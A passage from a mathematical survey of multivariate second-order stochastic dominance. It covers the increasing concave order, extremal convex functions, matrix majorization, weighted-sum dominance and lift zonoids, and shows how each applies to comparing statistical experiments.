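| min(x₁, x₂) | ½ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | ½ | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

Both utilities are minima of two planes, so both are increasing and concave. Someone who needs the goods in equal amounts ranks A first among the three risky lotteries, then D, then B. Someone who can use either good, but has no use for more than one unit in total, ranks B first, then D, then A. Both people are risk-averse under the definition, so the order neither requires nor rules out correlation aversion, the preference for having the two goods offset each other.

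The coupling theorem gives a more general reason. To rank A above B, we would have to spread A's outcome (1, 1) over B's outcomes while keeping its average at (1, 1). But no mixture of other points in the unit square averages to a corner. So if two lotteries have the same mean and all their outcomes are corners of the square, they are ranked only if they have the same distribution.

Moving the outcomes inside the square makes room for noise. Let M pay (¼, ¾) or (¾, ¼) with even odds. The following noise turns M into D:

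| Outcome of M | Moves to (0, 0) | Moves to (0, 1) | Moves to (1, 0) | Moves to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¾) | ¼ | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| (¾, ¼) | ¼ | 0 | ½ | ¼ |

Each row averages to the outcome it starts from, and each corner ends up with probability ¼. M also dominates B, since (¼, ¾) can move to (0, 1) with probability ¾ and to (1, 0) with probability ¼, and (¾, ¼) can move to the same corners with the probabilities swapped. M does not dominate A, because someone who needs the two goods in equal amounts gets an average utility of ¼ from M and ½ from A. So the order can rank risky prospects even when the dependence between the goods differs, as it does between M and D, but only when adding noise to the better prospect can produce the worse one.

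These comparisons depend on how the attributes are measured. Money has a natural unit, but a health index may not. Suppose a researcher replaces the index x₂ by its square, which keeps the states of health in the same order. The outcomes of A, B and D don't change, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but C becomes (½, ¼). C now has a lower average in the second component than the other three, so it no longer dominates any of them. Full first-order dominance isn't affected by such a change of scale, because an upper set remains an upper set. To use the increasing concave order, one has to agree that an even chance of health 0 or 1 has an average of ½, and that a risk-averse person would accept this average in its place.

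### Russell and Seo's definition

Economists had a definition of second-order dominance for vectors long before 2023. *Ordering uncertain prospects* (Russell and Seo, 1978) defines X as dominating Y when v(X) dominates v(Y) in the one-risk sense for every increasing concave v. Each v turns a bundle into a single number, so the one-risk rule can compare the two random numbers.

Requiring v(X) to dominate v(Y) as a single risk for every increasing concave v gives the same order as comparing expected utilities. Suppose that everyone with an increasing concave utility prefers X to Y, and take any increasing concave v. For any increasing concave function w of one number, the composite w(v(x)) is also increasing and concave. It is concave because v of a mixture is at least the mixture of the v's, w preserves this inequality because it is increasing, and w of a mixture is at least the mixture of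 the w's. Hence E[w(v(X))] ≥ E[w(v(Y))] for every such w, which is one-risk dominance of v(X) over v(Y). Conversely, one-risk dominance implies a mean at least as high, so if v(X) dominates v(Y) for every v, then E[v(X)] ≥ E[v(Y)] for every v.

The equivalence also shows why the definition is hard to use. The one-risk test is easy for any given v, but it must hold for every v. With v = min(x₁, x₂), A becomes a coin flip between 0 and 1 and B becomes a sure 0, so A dominates. With v = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), A is still a coin flip between 0 and 1 but B becomes a sure 1, so B dominates. Even if B had dominated both times, we would still have infinitely many other utilities to check.

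The definition connects the order to sets. One-risk dominance of v(X) over v(Y) means that the integral of P(v(X) ≤ s) over s, up to any level t, is no larger than the same integral for Y. The outcomes with v(x) ≤ s form a lower set whose complement is convex, and these sets grow as s rises. So the increasing concave order compares totals of the probabilities of lower sets, as any second-order definition built from sets must. The spacing of the sets matters as well as their shape. The utilities x₁ + x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)² have the same level sets on the unit square, but only the first is concave, because the level sets of the second get closer together as utility rises. In *Multivariate decision-making under risk aversion*, Shah (2010) extended Russell and Seo's definition to general vector spaces and discussed a set-based version by Olson (1990).

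Bedard, Goeree and Sun are therefore wrong to say that the literature contained no multivariate definition. Petrová describes the field better in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance for Multivariate Normal Distribution*, writing that researchers do not agree on a definition. The increasing concave order does, however, lack an equivalent of the area test.

### Why there is no short list of test utilities

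The capped utilities min(x, t) are enough for one risk because extremal convex functions, those that cannot be split into different convex functions, have a simple form on an interval. Johansen (1973), in *The Extremal Convex Functions*, ignores positive multiples and affine terms when comparing functions. A convex function f is therefore extremal if, whenever it is the average of two convex functions, each is a non-negative multiple of f plus an affine function. Blaschke and Pick showed in 1916 that every extremal function on an interval is the larger of two straight lines. Reversing the sign gives the capped utilities and their decreasing mirror images, up to positive multiples and affine terms.

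By a theorem of Choquet, every non-negative convex function on a cube is a mixture of extremal ones. *Extremal rank-one convex integrands and a conjecture of Šverák* (2018) uses this to show that Jensen's inequality holds for all such functions if it holds for the extremal ones. The same argument works for comparing prospects, so one can always restrict the test to extremal functions, and the question is how much work that saves.

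In the plane, Johansen found that checking only extremal functions hardly narrows the set of functions to check. Johansen's first theorem concerns convex functions that are the maximum of finitely many planes. Such a function divides its domain into polygons, one for each plane, and it is extremal if exactly three polygons meet at every corner point inside the domain. If the domain is not the whole plane, every polygon must also have a corner point inside the domain, and a path of edges inside the domain must join any two corner points.

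Suppose f is the average of two convex functions g and h. The proof shows, one polygon at a time, that g is a multiple of f plus an affine function. Wherever f is affine, g and h must be too, because if one curved upwards the other would have to curve downwards, which a convex function cannot do. After subtracting affine terms, we can assume that f, g and h are all zero on one polygon, and choose a multiple of f that equals g on a neighbouring one. At the corner where these two polygons meet a third, the third shares an edge with each of them. An affine function is determined by its values on two edges that meet at an angle, so the multiple of f also equals g on the third polygon. Repeating this step extends the match to the whole domain.

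Where four polygons meet, the argument fails and the function may split. For example, a person with utility min(x₁, ½) + min(x₂, ½) has no use for more than half a unit of either good. Four regions meet at (½, ½), and the utility is the sum of two one-good utilities. Capping the total at 1 − δ, for some small δ, replaces that point with two points, (½, ½ − δ) and (½ − δ, ½), where three regions meet. By Johansen's theorem, the capped utility cannot be split, although it never differs from the original by more than δ.

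Johansen's second theorem shows that extremal convex functions can approximate every finite continuous convex function on a convex set in the plane as closely as we like, uniformly on any compact convex subset. The proof first replaces the function by a maximum of finitely many planes. It then adds small multiples of simple functions so that each polygon has a corner point and the corner points are connected. Finally, at every point where more than three polygons meet, it cuts off the tip with one more plane, as in the example. Bronshtein's *Extremal convex functions* (1978) extended the result to any number of dimensions above one.

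Neither of them identified all the extremal functions. Johansen states that the class found is only part of the full set, but its members come arbitrarily close to every concave function. Any list of test utilities that generates the plain concave order must come arbitrarily close to every extremal concave function, apart from scale and affine terms. Since the extremal functions come arbitrarily close to all concave functions, the list must too. In particular, no fixed number of planes is enough, whereas two lines are always enough with one risk.

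The theorems concern all convex functions, but they also imply that the increasing concave order has no short list. On a bounded set of outcomes, adding a large enough multiple of x₁ + x₂ makes any concave utility with bounded slopes increasing. If the increasing concave order had a short list, adding x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ to ensure equal means would therefore give a short list for the plain order, and no such list exists.

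Chen concludes from Johansen's work that comparing experiments with more than two states is computationally intractable, especially with infinitely many signals. This is fair for infinite prospects but too strong for finite ones, where we can look for a coupling instead of checking every utility. The density theorem does rule out a formula like the area test, which decides the comparison with one integral for each threshold.

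### Normal distributions

The plain concave order has a simple, exact test for some families of distributions. A normal vector X is fully described by its mean and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and covariances of its components. The variance of a weighted sum w·X is wᵀΣw. According to its abstract, *Multivariate convex orderings, dependence, and stochastic equality* (1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for normal vectors. Müller (2001), in *Stochastic ordering of multivariate normal distributions*, derives conditions for several orders from a single identity.

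For normal X and Y, X dominates Y in the plain concave order if and only if they have the same mean and every weighted sum, with weights of any sign, has at least as large a variance under Y as under X. The variance condition is equivalent to Σ_Y − Σ_X being positive semi-definite. If both conditions hold, adding independent normal noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_Y − Σ_X to X gives the distribution of Y. If the means are equal but the variance condition fails for some weights w, a person with the concave utility −(w·x)² prefers Y.

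Yin reports that Pan, Qiu and Hu (2016) proved the same equivalence for elliptical distributions, which include the normal and the fatter-tailed Student t. X and Y must come from the same elliptical family and differ only in location and dispersion matrix. For such X and Y, agreement about every weighted sum implies agreement among all concave utilities of the vector.

For the increasing concave order the known conditions leave a gap. In the direction used here, they are as follows:

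- X dominates Y if its mean is at least as high in every component and Σ_Y − Σ_X is positive semi-definite.
- If X dominates Y, then its mean is at least as high in every component, and every weighted sum with non-negative weights has at least as large a variance under Y.

The identity behind Müller's results shows where the first condition comes from. Let X_λ be a normal vector whose mean and covariance matrix lie a fraction λ of the way from those of X to those of Y. For a smooth utility u with gradient ∇u and matrix of second derivatives H,

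E[u(Y)] − E[u(X)] = ∫ E[(μ_Y − μ_X)·∇u(X_λ) + ½ tr((Σ_Y − Σ_X)H(X_λ))] dλ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1 and tr denoting the sum of the diagonal entries. An increasing u has a non-negative gradient, so a lower mean makes the first term negative or zero. For a concave u and a positive semi-definite Σ_Y − Σ_X, the second term is never positive either. Yin proves a corresponding identity for elliptical distributions.

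Yin remarks that conditions that are both necessary and sufficient seem to be unknown for the increasing order. With equal means there is no gap, because the two orders then agree and the condition for the plain order is exact. With unequal means, a simple pair of normal vectors shows that neither of the two conditions is exact. Let G and H be standard normal variables, and compare

X = (m + ½G, m − ½G) with Y = (H, H).

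For non-negative weights, the weighted sum has variance ¼(w₁ − w₂)² under X and (w₁ + w₂)² under Y, so the necessary condition holds for every m ≥ 0. The sufficient condition fails for every m, because the difference between the two components varies under X but is always zero under Y.

X dominates Y exactly when m is at least ½E[|G|], which is about 0.40. A person with utility min(x₁, x₂) has expected utility m − ½E[|G|] from X and 0 from Y, so X does not dominate Y when m is smaller. Suppose instead that m is at least ½E[|G|]. The smaller component of X, m − ½|G|, then has mean at least 0, and its distribution function crosses that of H exactly once, starting below it. By Hanoch and Levy's shortcut for one risk, this component dominates H. We can therefore construct H together with |G| so that the conditional mean of H given |G| never exceeds the smaller component of X. It then doesn't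 exceed the larger one either, so X dominates Y by the coupling theorem.

A higher mean can thus make up for extra variance in some directions, which it cannot do under first-order dominance. Petrová proves that one normal vector dominates another in the full first-order sense only if their covariance matrices are equal and the first vector's mean is at least as high in every component.

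## Majorization of matrices and dominance of weighted sums

When all scenarios are equally likely, the coupling theorem becomes a statement about matrices. Write a prospect as a matrix with one row for each scenario and one column for each attribute. A matrix Y majorizes a matrix X of the same size if X = PY for some doubly stochastic matrix P. Row i of X is then

xᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼyⱼ,

an average of the bundles in Y. P averages whole bundles, so a row that takes in 30% of another row's wealth also takes in 30% of its health. Marshall, Olkin and Arnold, in *Inequalities*, a later book than the one by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, devote chapter 15 to multivariate majorization.

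As with lists, the riskier matrix ranks higher. Y majorizes X exactly when X dominates Y in the plain concave order. To see this, suppose first that X = PY, and let scenario i of X lead to row j of Y with probability pᵢⱼ. Each column of P adds up to 1, so every row of Y comes up with probability 1/n, where n is the number of scenarios. The average of Y in scenario i is xᵢ, so Y is X plus noise with conditional mean zero. Conversely, a coupling assigns a probability mᵢⱼ to each pair of rows, and the numbers n·mᵢⱼ form a doubly stochastic matrix P with X = PY. (If X has identical rows, they share the probability equally.)

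The noise that turned M into D in the previous section is an example. With four equally likely scenarios, each of M's two outcomes occurs in two of them. Writing each row of the noise table twice gives a 4 × 4 doubly stochastic matrix P with M = PD.

The columns of P must add up to 1 as well as the rows, because otherwise X could consist of n copies of Y's best bundle. When the means differ, the coupling theorem implies that X dominates Y in the increasing concave order if and only if there is a doubly stochastic P for which X is at least as large as PY in every entry.

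In *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, Mosler proves that several other conditions are equivalent to X = PY. One is that X is a mixture of copies of Y with their rows permuted, which follows from Birkhoff's theorem that every doubly stochastic matrix is a mixture of permutation matrices. Mosler also covers matrices with different numbers of rows. We can repeat the rows of each until the numbers match, so the method works for any prospect with rational probabilities.

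### Inequality in several goods

Economists use the same relation to compare inequality, with persons as rows and goods as columns. Mosler names Kolm's *Multidimensional Egalitarianisms* (1977) as the seminal economic paper. If Y majorizes X, every risk-averse observer who is equally likely to become any member of the society they enter prefers the society described by X.

With several goods, majorization requires more than making each good more equal. Suppose one person is wealthy and ill, with the bundle (1, 0), and another is poor and healthy, with (0, 1). Moving half a unit of wealth from the first to the second gives (½, 0) and (½, 1). Wealth is now equal and health is as unequal as before, but the original matrix does not majorize the new one, because every average of the two original bundles has components that add up to 1. An observer with utility min(x₁ + x₂, 1) is worse off after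 the transfer, with an average of ¾ instead of 1, because the ill person has lost wealth that compensated for the illness.

If the transfer continues until all the wealth has moved, one person has everything and the other nothing, so B has become A in the notation of the test lotteries. Matrix majorization ranks neither A nor B above the other, although many people would call A the more unequal society. Mosler remarks that majorization is about people being different, which is easy to mistake for a contrast between rich and poor when there is only one good.

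### Why pairwise transfers are not enough

With one good, Muirhead's result breaks any doubly stochastic averaging into transfers between two people at a time. The natural counterpart for several goods replaces the bundles a and b by

λa + (1 − λ)b and (1 − λ)a + λb,

with the same λ between 0 and 1 for every good. With only two people, one such transfer is always enough, because every 2 × 2 doubly stochastic matrix has this form. With three people and two goods, pairwise transfers can fail.

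Let three people have the bundles (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), the corners of a triangle. Averaging them with the matrix

| | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Third person | ½ | 0 | ½ |

gives (1.5, 1.5), (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), the midpoints of the three sides. All rows and columns add up to 1, so the corners majorize the midpoints.

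No sequence of pairwise transfers leads from the corners to the midpoints. Transfers with λ = 0 or λ = 1 only swap people or leave them where they are. Suppose the first transfer that does more is between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both people move inwards along the side that joins them. From then on, every bundle is an average of these two new bundles and (0, 0), so it lies in a smaller triangle. This triangle touches each of the other two sides only at (0, 0), so the midpoints of those sides cannot be reached. The same argument rules out a first transfer along either of the other sides, however small.

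Mosler concludes that the core of majorization is averaging, not pairwise transfers. This holds for a population of fixed size, but pairwise transfers no longer fail if we copy the population. With two people at each corner of the triangle, one person from each of two corners can move to the midpoint between them. Three such transfers, one along each side, put two people at each midpoint.

This works whenever X = PY and the entries of P are rational. Let k be a common denominator of the entries, and make k copies of everyone. For each i and j, put k·pᵢⱼ of the people with bundle yⱼ into group i. Since the columns of P sum to 1, this uses each person exactly once. The average bundle of the k people in group i is xᵢ, and finitely many pairwise transfers can give each of them that bundle. An inequality index that never rises after a pairwise transfer and doesn't change when the population is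 copied must therefore respect matrix majorization for every rational P. For risk, copying means splitting a scenario into several less likely ones with the same outcome, which leaves the prospect unchanged.

### Comparing weighted sums

The plain concave order requires one P that works for all attributes. The weakest alternative compares the attributes one at a time, so each column can have its own averaging matrix. Mosler calls this marginal majorization. It is called column majorization when the attributes are in the columns, as they are here, and row majorization when they are in the rows. It does not take dependence between the attributes into account, so A, B and D are equivalent under it.

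Weighted-sum dominance lies between the two. It holds if w·X = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ dominates w·Y in the second order for every vector of weights w in some permitted set. The two main versions permit either all non-negative weights or arbitrary ones. Arbitrary weights include both w and −w, so X and Y must have equal means. For matrices, the version with arbitrary weights is directional majorization. *Majorizations for probability distributions, column stochastic matrices and their linear preservers* (2025) defines it to hold if, for each w, there is a doubly stochastic matrix Q with Xw = QYw. Q may depend on w, whereas matrix majorization requires the same P for every w.

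Weighted-sum dominance requires everyone with a utility of the form φ(w·x), where φ is increasing and concave, to agree on the ranking by expected utility. These utilities are concave in the whole bundle, and they are also increasing if the weights are non-negative. So the increasing concave order implies weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights, and the plain concave order implies it with arbitrary weights. Both versions therefore rank C above A, B and D and pass the first check on a second-order definition.

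The weighted sums of the test lotteries are:

| Lottery | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or w₁ + w₂ | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| B | w₁ or w₂ | 1 | −1 or 1 |
| C | ½(w₁ + w₂) | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0, w₁, w₂ or w₁ + w₂ | 0, 1, 1 or 2 | −1, 0, 0 or 1 |

For non-negative weights, let s be the smaller weight and l the larger. Written as four equally likely amounts in increasing order, the sums have these running totals:

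| Lottery | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | s | 2s | 2s + l | 2s + 2l |
| D | 0 | s | s + l | 2s + 2l |
| A | 0 | 0 | s + l | 2s + 2l |

No entry for B is below the corresponding entry for D, and no entry for D is below the corresponding entry for A. With non-negative weights, B therefore dominates D and D dominates A, although the increasing concave order ranks none of the three. The two orders differ because weighted-sum dominance covers only people who will exchange one good for the other at a fixed rate, which excludes the person with utility min(x₁, x₂), who prefers A. The people it covers treat the goods as substitutes, so they prefer a lottery in which the goods offset each other.

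The ranking does not hold for arbitrary weights. The difference between the two goods is always 0 under A but −1 or 1 under B, so with weights (1, −1), A ranks first, then D, then B.

The weights are most naturally read as prices. Muliere and Scarsini's *Multivariate decisions with unknown price vector* (1989) considers people who choose among random bundles of commodities and care only about what a bundle is worth in money. If they do not know the prices, a bundle is a safe choice when it dominates at all possible prices. The paper treats risk aversion and constraints on the prices as special cases. For example, if one good is known to cost between one and two times as much as the other, fewer weights need checking and dominance is easier to establish. Hamel and Kostner similarly use a cone that describes how outcomes are ordered to determine the permitted weights.

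The weights can be read as prices only if prices do not depend on the outcome. Suppose the prices are (2, 0) whenever B yields (1, 0), and (0, 2) whenever B yields (0, 1). Then B is always worth 2 and C is always worth 1, even though C dominates B at any fixed prices. If prices are random but independent of the bundles, dominance still holds, because it holds for each price vector and therefore on average.

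Mosler calls the comparison with arbitrary weights "price majorization" and relates it to a ranking of social inequality by Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*. Negative prices are an odd assumption for ordinary goods, and without them B would dominate A. Negative weights make more sense if the components are the returns on two assets and the weights describe a portfolio, because a negative weight is then a short sale.

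No market sets a price at which people can trade health for wealth. Weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights then assumes that everyone can make up for poor health with enough money at some constant rate. Anyone who doubts this should not accept that risk aversion alone implies ranking B over A.

For normal vectors, weighted-sum dominance with non-negative weights is the same as the previous section's necessary condition for the increasing concave order. This condition is not sufficient, as the pair (m + ½G, m − ½G) and (H, H) showed.

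### The lift zonoid

The comparison with arbitrary weights has a geometric form. Koshevoy and Mosler (1998), in *Lift zonoids, random convex hulls and the variability of random vectors*, represent a random vector by a convex set with one more dimension than the vector. To construct it, take a share g(x) between 0 and 1 of the probability at each outcome x. Record the total probability taken and the amount of each attribute that comes with it:

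(E[g(X)], E[g(X)X]).

The lift zonoid of X is the set of all points we can get by varying g. With one attribute, it is the region between a lower curve, which gives the smallest amount of the attribute that a given share of the probability can account for, and an upper curve, which gives the largest.

Koshevoy and Mosler prove that the lift zonoid of Y contains that of X if and only if every weighted sum of X, with weights of any sign, is at most as risky as the same sum of Y. The reason is that a convex set contains another exactly when it extends at least as far in every direction. In the direction (p₀, p), the lift zonoid of X extends furthest if we take all the probability at outcomes with p₀ + p·x > 0 and none elsewhere. It then reaches

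E[max(0, p₀ + p·X)].

For a fixed p, varying p₀ gives the one-risk test for the weighted sum p·X, stated in terms of excesses over a threshold instead of shortfalls below it. Varying p as well extends the test to all the weights.

The lift zonoid of C is the line segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, ½, ½), and all the others contain it. Under A, both components are zero with probability ½, so A's lift zonoid contains the point (½, 0, 0). D's does not, because that probability is only ¼ under D. D's lift zonoid is a solid body, while those of A and B are flat parallelograms in different planes. None of these three contains another, which confirms that A, B and D are unranked with arbitrary weights.

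Koshevoy (1997), in *The Lorenz zonotope and multivariate majorizations*, applies the same idea to the distribution of commodities among people. The Lorenz zonotope is a lift zonoid with each commodity measured relative to its mean, and it generalises the Lorenz curve used for incomes. Mosler proposes its volume as a Gini index for several goods. The volume cannot fall when inequality rises in the sense of the order, but it can be zero, as under complete equality, even when goods are shared unequally. It is ¼ for D but zero for A, where half of the people have everything and the other half have nothing, because with two goods the zonotope is flat whenever there are only two kinds of people.

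Koshevoy and Mosler also show that the lift zonoid determines the distribution of a random vector. If X and Y each have independent components, the order agrees with the plain concave order. Each component of Y is then a noisier version of the matching component of X, and we can add the noise to each component separately.

### When every weighted sum is safer but the prospect is not

In general, even agreement on every weighted sum with arbitrary weights does not imply agreement among all concave utilities. The triangle from the discussion of transfers gives an example. Let

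- X pay (1.5, 1.5), (0, 1.5) or (1.5, 0) with equal probability,
- Y pay (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability.

X pays the midpoints of the sides, and Y pays the corners or the centre. Both have the mean (1, 1).

For any weights, subtracting the common mean from all the weighted sums gives the centre the value 0 and the three corners values that add up to 0. One corner value is at least as large in absolute value as each of the others and does not share their sign. Reversing all the signs does not change how risky a sum is, so we can assume the corners have the values −(r + s), s and r, with r ≥ s ≥ 0. The midpoints then have the values −r/2, −s/2 and (r + s)/2.

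To compare the two sums, split each prospect into twelve equally likely scenarios, so that each value appears four times for X and three times for Y. With the values in increasing order, the running totals are:

| Scenarios counted | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2r | −3r − 3s |
| 8 | −2r − 2s | −3r − s |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

X's total is never lower than Y's in any row. Checking these rows is enough because, between them, X's total is linear while Y's is convex and so stays on or below the line joining its own values. Every weighted sum of X is therefore at most as risky as the same weighted sum of Y.

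Yet a person with the concave utility

u(x) = min(2 − x₁ − x₂, x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1)

prefers Y. This utility is −1 everywhere on the edge of the triangle and rises to 0 at the centre. All of X's outcomes are on the edge, so X gives an average of −1. Y reaches the centre a quarter of the time and gives −¾.

Y also does better under an increasing utility. Adding x₁ + x₂ to the utility gives min(2, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), which is increasing and concave. Its average is 1 under X and 1¼ under Y, so X does not dominate Y in the increasing concave order either.

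If noise spreads a midpoint over points of the triangle without changing its average, it can only move the midpoint along the side that contains it. Such noise added to X therefore puts no probability on the centre, where Y has probability 1/4. Weighted sums do not reveal this, because each one projects the triangle onto a line, where the projected centre lies between other outcomes that can take its place.

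The problem would not arise without the centre. Suppose the outcomes of Y are the corners of a triangle or, more generally, are affinely independent, meaning that no outcome is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. If X is safer than Y in every weighted sum, all of X's outcomes lie in the convex hull of Y's. Each outcome of X is then a weighted average of Y's outcomes in exactly one way. If we move from each outcome of X to the outcomes of Y with these weights as probabilities, the resulting distribution is that of Y, because the two means are equal. X therefore dominates Y in the plain concave order.

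### Comparing statistical experiments

Economists have recently used weighted-sum dominance to study information, and the example with the centre of the triangle appears there too. Chen compares statistical experiments, which produce a signal whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. As in Blackwell's order, an experiment ranks higher if it leads to more dispersed beliefs. Blackwell's order compares the beliefs using all convex functions, while Chen's Linear-Blackwell order uses the linear convex order, which compares only their weighted sums, with arbitrary weights.

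In Chen's main example, one experiment reveals the state with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise uninformative, while another always rules out one of the false states. With three equally likely states, the first experiment moves the belief to a corner of the triangle of beliefs or leaves it at the centre, and the second moves it to the midpoint of a side. When ε = ¼, the resulting beliefs are Y and X from above, up to scale. When ε is very small, the first experiment seems clearly more informative. Blackwell's order does not rank it above the second for any positive ε, but the Linear-Blackwell order does for every ε up to ½.

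A simple task shows why Blackwell's order does not rank the first experiment above the second. Suppose the decision maker has to name a state that is false. After the second experiment, the decision maker always succeeds, because the signal has ruled a state out. After the first, the decision maker has to guess whenever the signal is uninformative, and so fails with overall probability ε/3. The failure probability for a given belief is the smallest of its three components, which is the utility u from the triangle example after a change of scale.

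Chen proves that one experiment ranks above another in the Linear-Blackwell order exactly when it is at least as useful in every decision between two actions. With two actions, the best payoff equals the payoff of the first action plus max(0, d), where d is the expected gain from switching to the second. Since d is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, comparing weighted sums is enough for these decisions. This task offers three actions, while Chen's result concerns decisions between two.

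The result extends to longer lists of actions if they can be ordered so that, for every belief, the expected payoff never falls and then rises again. Chen splits such a problem into a series of choices between neighbouring actions. The task of naming a false state has no such order, because whichever state is in the middle of the list, some belief makes it the worst one to name and its two neighbours equally good.

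Chen also reports that the two orders coincide for finitely many signals if the likelihood vectors of the higher-ranked experiment are affinely independent. A likelihood vector lists a signal's probability in each state. The condition as worded is too weak. With ε = 0.1, the first experiment has the four likelihood vectors (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.9, 0), (0, 0, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which are affinely independent, but the two orders differ. The beliefs must be affinely independent, as in the argument for triangles above, or equivalently the likelihood vectors must be linearly independent.

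A related mathematical result explains why the same tools apply to risks and to experiments. In *Asymptotic and Catalytic Matrix Majorization*, Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023) use "matrix majorization" in a different sense, to mean that a single stochastic matrix can turn one list of probability distributions into another. For experiments, such a matrix adds noise to the signal. *A simplified and unified generalization of some majorization results* (2018) shows that this is possible exactly when doubly stochastic averaging turns one list of likelihood ratios into the other. These ratios are the distributions divided by a common reference distribution, and the averaging weights each signal by its probability under that reference. The two meanings of the term are therefore linked, but a reader has to check whether the rows of a matrix are outcomes or probabilities.

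Chen's largest application is to contracts in which an employer cannot observe what a worker does and pays according to a signal. The state is the worker's action. A payment scheme affects the worker's incentives only through the expected utility of the payment under each action, and the possible lists of these expected utilities form a lift zonoid, up to scale. If one signal has a larger zonoid than another, the employer can use it to reproduce the incentives of any scheme based on the other. Chen proves that one signal ranks above another in the Linear-Blackwell order exactly when it can induce every action that the other can, for all utility and cost functions of the worker. Equivalently, the employer's minimum cost of inducing a given action is never higher with the first signal than with the second. These results assume upper and lower limits on payments, so the employer cannot use very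 large penalties after rare but revealing signals.

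## Integrated distribution and survival functions

The increasing concave order and weighted-sum dominance both start from a class of utilities. One can also start from the area test for one risk, which compares I(t) = ∫ F(x) dx at every t, extend the integral to several attributes, and ask whose preferences the result describes. For two attributes, let

J(a₁, a₂) = ∫∫ F(s, t) ds dt,

with s running up to a₁ and t up to a₂. This gives a test with one integral for each pair of thresholds, which the increasing concave order lacks. But the people who agree with the test are not simply the risk-averse ones.

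### Products of shortfalls and products of excesses

With one risk, I(t) is the average shortfall below t. With two, J is the average product of two shortfalls:

J(a₁, a₂) = E[(a₁ − X₁)₊ (a₂ − X₂)₊],

where z₊ is the larger of z and 0. To see this, write (a₁ − X₁)₊ as the integral of 1[X₁ ≤ s] over all s up to a₁, and (a₂ − X₂)₊ in the same way. The product of the two indicators has the expected value F(s, t), so taking expectations gives J. In the same way, integrating S upwards from (a₁, a₂) gives the average product of excesses, E[(X₁ − a₁)₊ (X₂ − a₂)₊].

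Theorem 4.1 of Mosler and Scarsini identifies the utilities behind both integrals. For two attributes and the second degree, it has two parts:

- J is no larger for X than for Y at any thresholds if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u that is a constant minus a mixture of products (a₁ − x₁)₊(a₂ − x₂)₊.
- The integral of S from above is no smaller for X than for Y at any thresholds if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u that is a constant plus a mixture of products (x₁ − a₁)₊(x₂ − a₂)₊.

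A mixture here is a sum or integral with non-negative weights. An inequality that holds for each product also holds for any mixture of them, because Fubini's theorem lets us take the expectation before summing or integrating. Conversely, each product gives a utility in the class, so if every utility in the class agrees on the ranking, the inequality holds at each pair of thresholds. The theorem covers any number of attributes and higher degrees, where repeated integration raises each factor to a higher power. With no integration, it gives the two orthant orders.

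For the test lotteries, J takes these values at three pairs of thresholds (smaller is better):

| Thresholds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| (1, 1) | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| (½, 2) | ½ | ¼ | 0 | 3/8 |

B dominates A, because A's value exceeds B's by ½·min(a₁, 1)·min(a₂, 1) at non-negative thresholds. D is an even mixture of A and B, so its value is the average of theirs, and it ranks between them. C and D both have independent components, since a constant is independent of anything, so J is the product of the two one-risk integrals. Each integral is smaller for C, so C dominates D and therefore also A.

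B and C, however, are unranked, because B does better at (1, 1) and C does better at (½, 2). Integrating F therefore fails the first check on a second-order definition. A person with the utility −(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) prefers B, since this utility is 0 at both outcomes of B and −¼ at C. The utility is linear in each good separately, so the person is indifferent to fair gambles in one good. But on the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0), its minimum is at the midpoint, so the person would rather gamble on the two endpoints than receive their average.

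Integrating S reverses the rankings. Replacing each outcome x by 1 − x leaves all four lotteries unchanged, so the integral of S from (1 − a₁, 1 − a₂) equals J(a₁, a₂). The numbers in the table still apply, but now larger is better. A dominates D, and D dominates B and C. A sure ½ of each good thus ranks below two independent coin flips with the same means. As with one risk, integrating S from above describes people who like spread, so it cannot define risk aversion.

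### Conditions on derivatives and on the marginals

Economists reached the order based on J differently, through the signs of derivatives. Here u₁ is the derivative of u in the first attribute, u₁₂ is the mixed derivative, and so on. Hadar and Russell, in *Stochastic Dominance in Choice under Uncertainty* (1974), and Levy and Paroush, in *Toward multivariate efficiency criteria* (1974), gave sufficient conditions for two attributes. *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (Perez, 2018) collects and extends these conditions. *Social Shock Sharing and Stochastic Dominance* (Muller, 2019) credits Levy and Paroush with first using the condition u₁₂ ≤ 0.

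That condition makes the two goods substitutes, in the sense that having more of one lowers the value of an extra unit of the other. If u₁₂ ≥ 0, they are complements. Atkinson and Bourguignon (1982), in *The Comparison of Multi-Dimensioned Distributions of Economic Status*, treated both cases. Their second-order classes require the following signs:

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| u₁, u₂ | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 |
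| u₁₁, u₂₂ | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| u₁₂ | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| u₁₁₂, u₁₂₂ | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 |
| u₁₁₂₂ | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| Function to integrate from below | F | 1 − S |

The first-order versions use only the signs of u₁, u₂ and u₁₂ and compare F or S point by point.

Suppose that all outcomes lie in the unit square, and let I₁ and I₂ be the one-risk integrals for the two components. In the case of substitutes, X dominates Y if and only if

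- I₁(t) and I₂(t) are no larger for X than for Y at any t from 0 to 1, and
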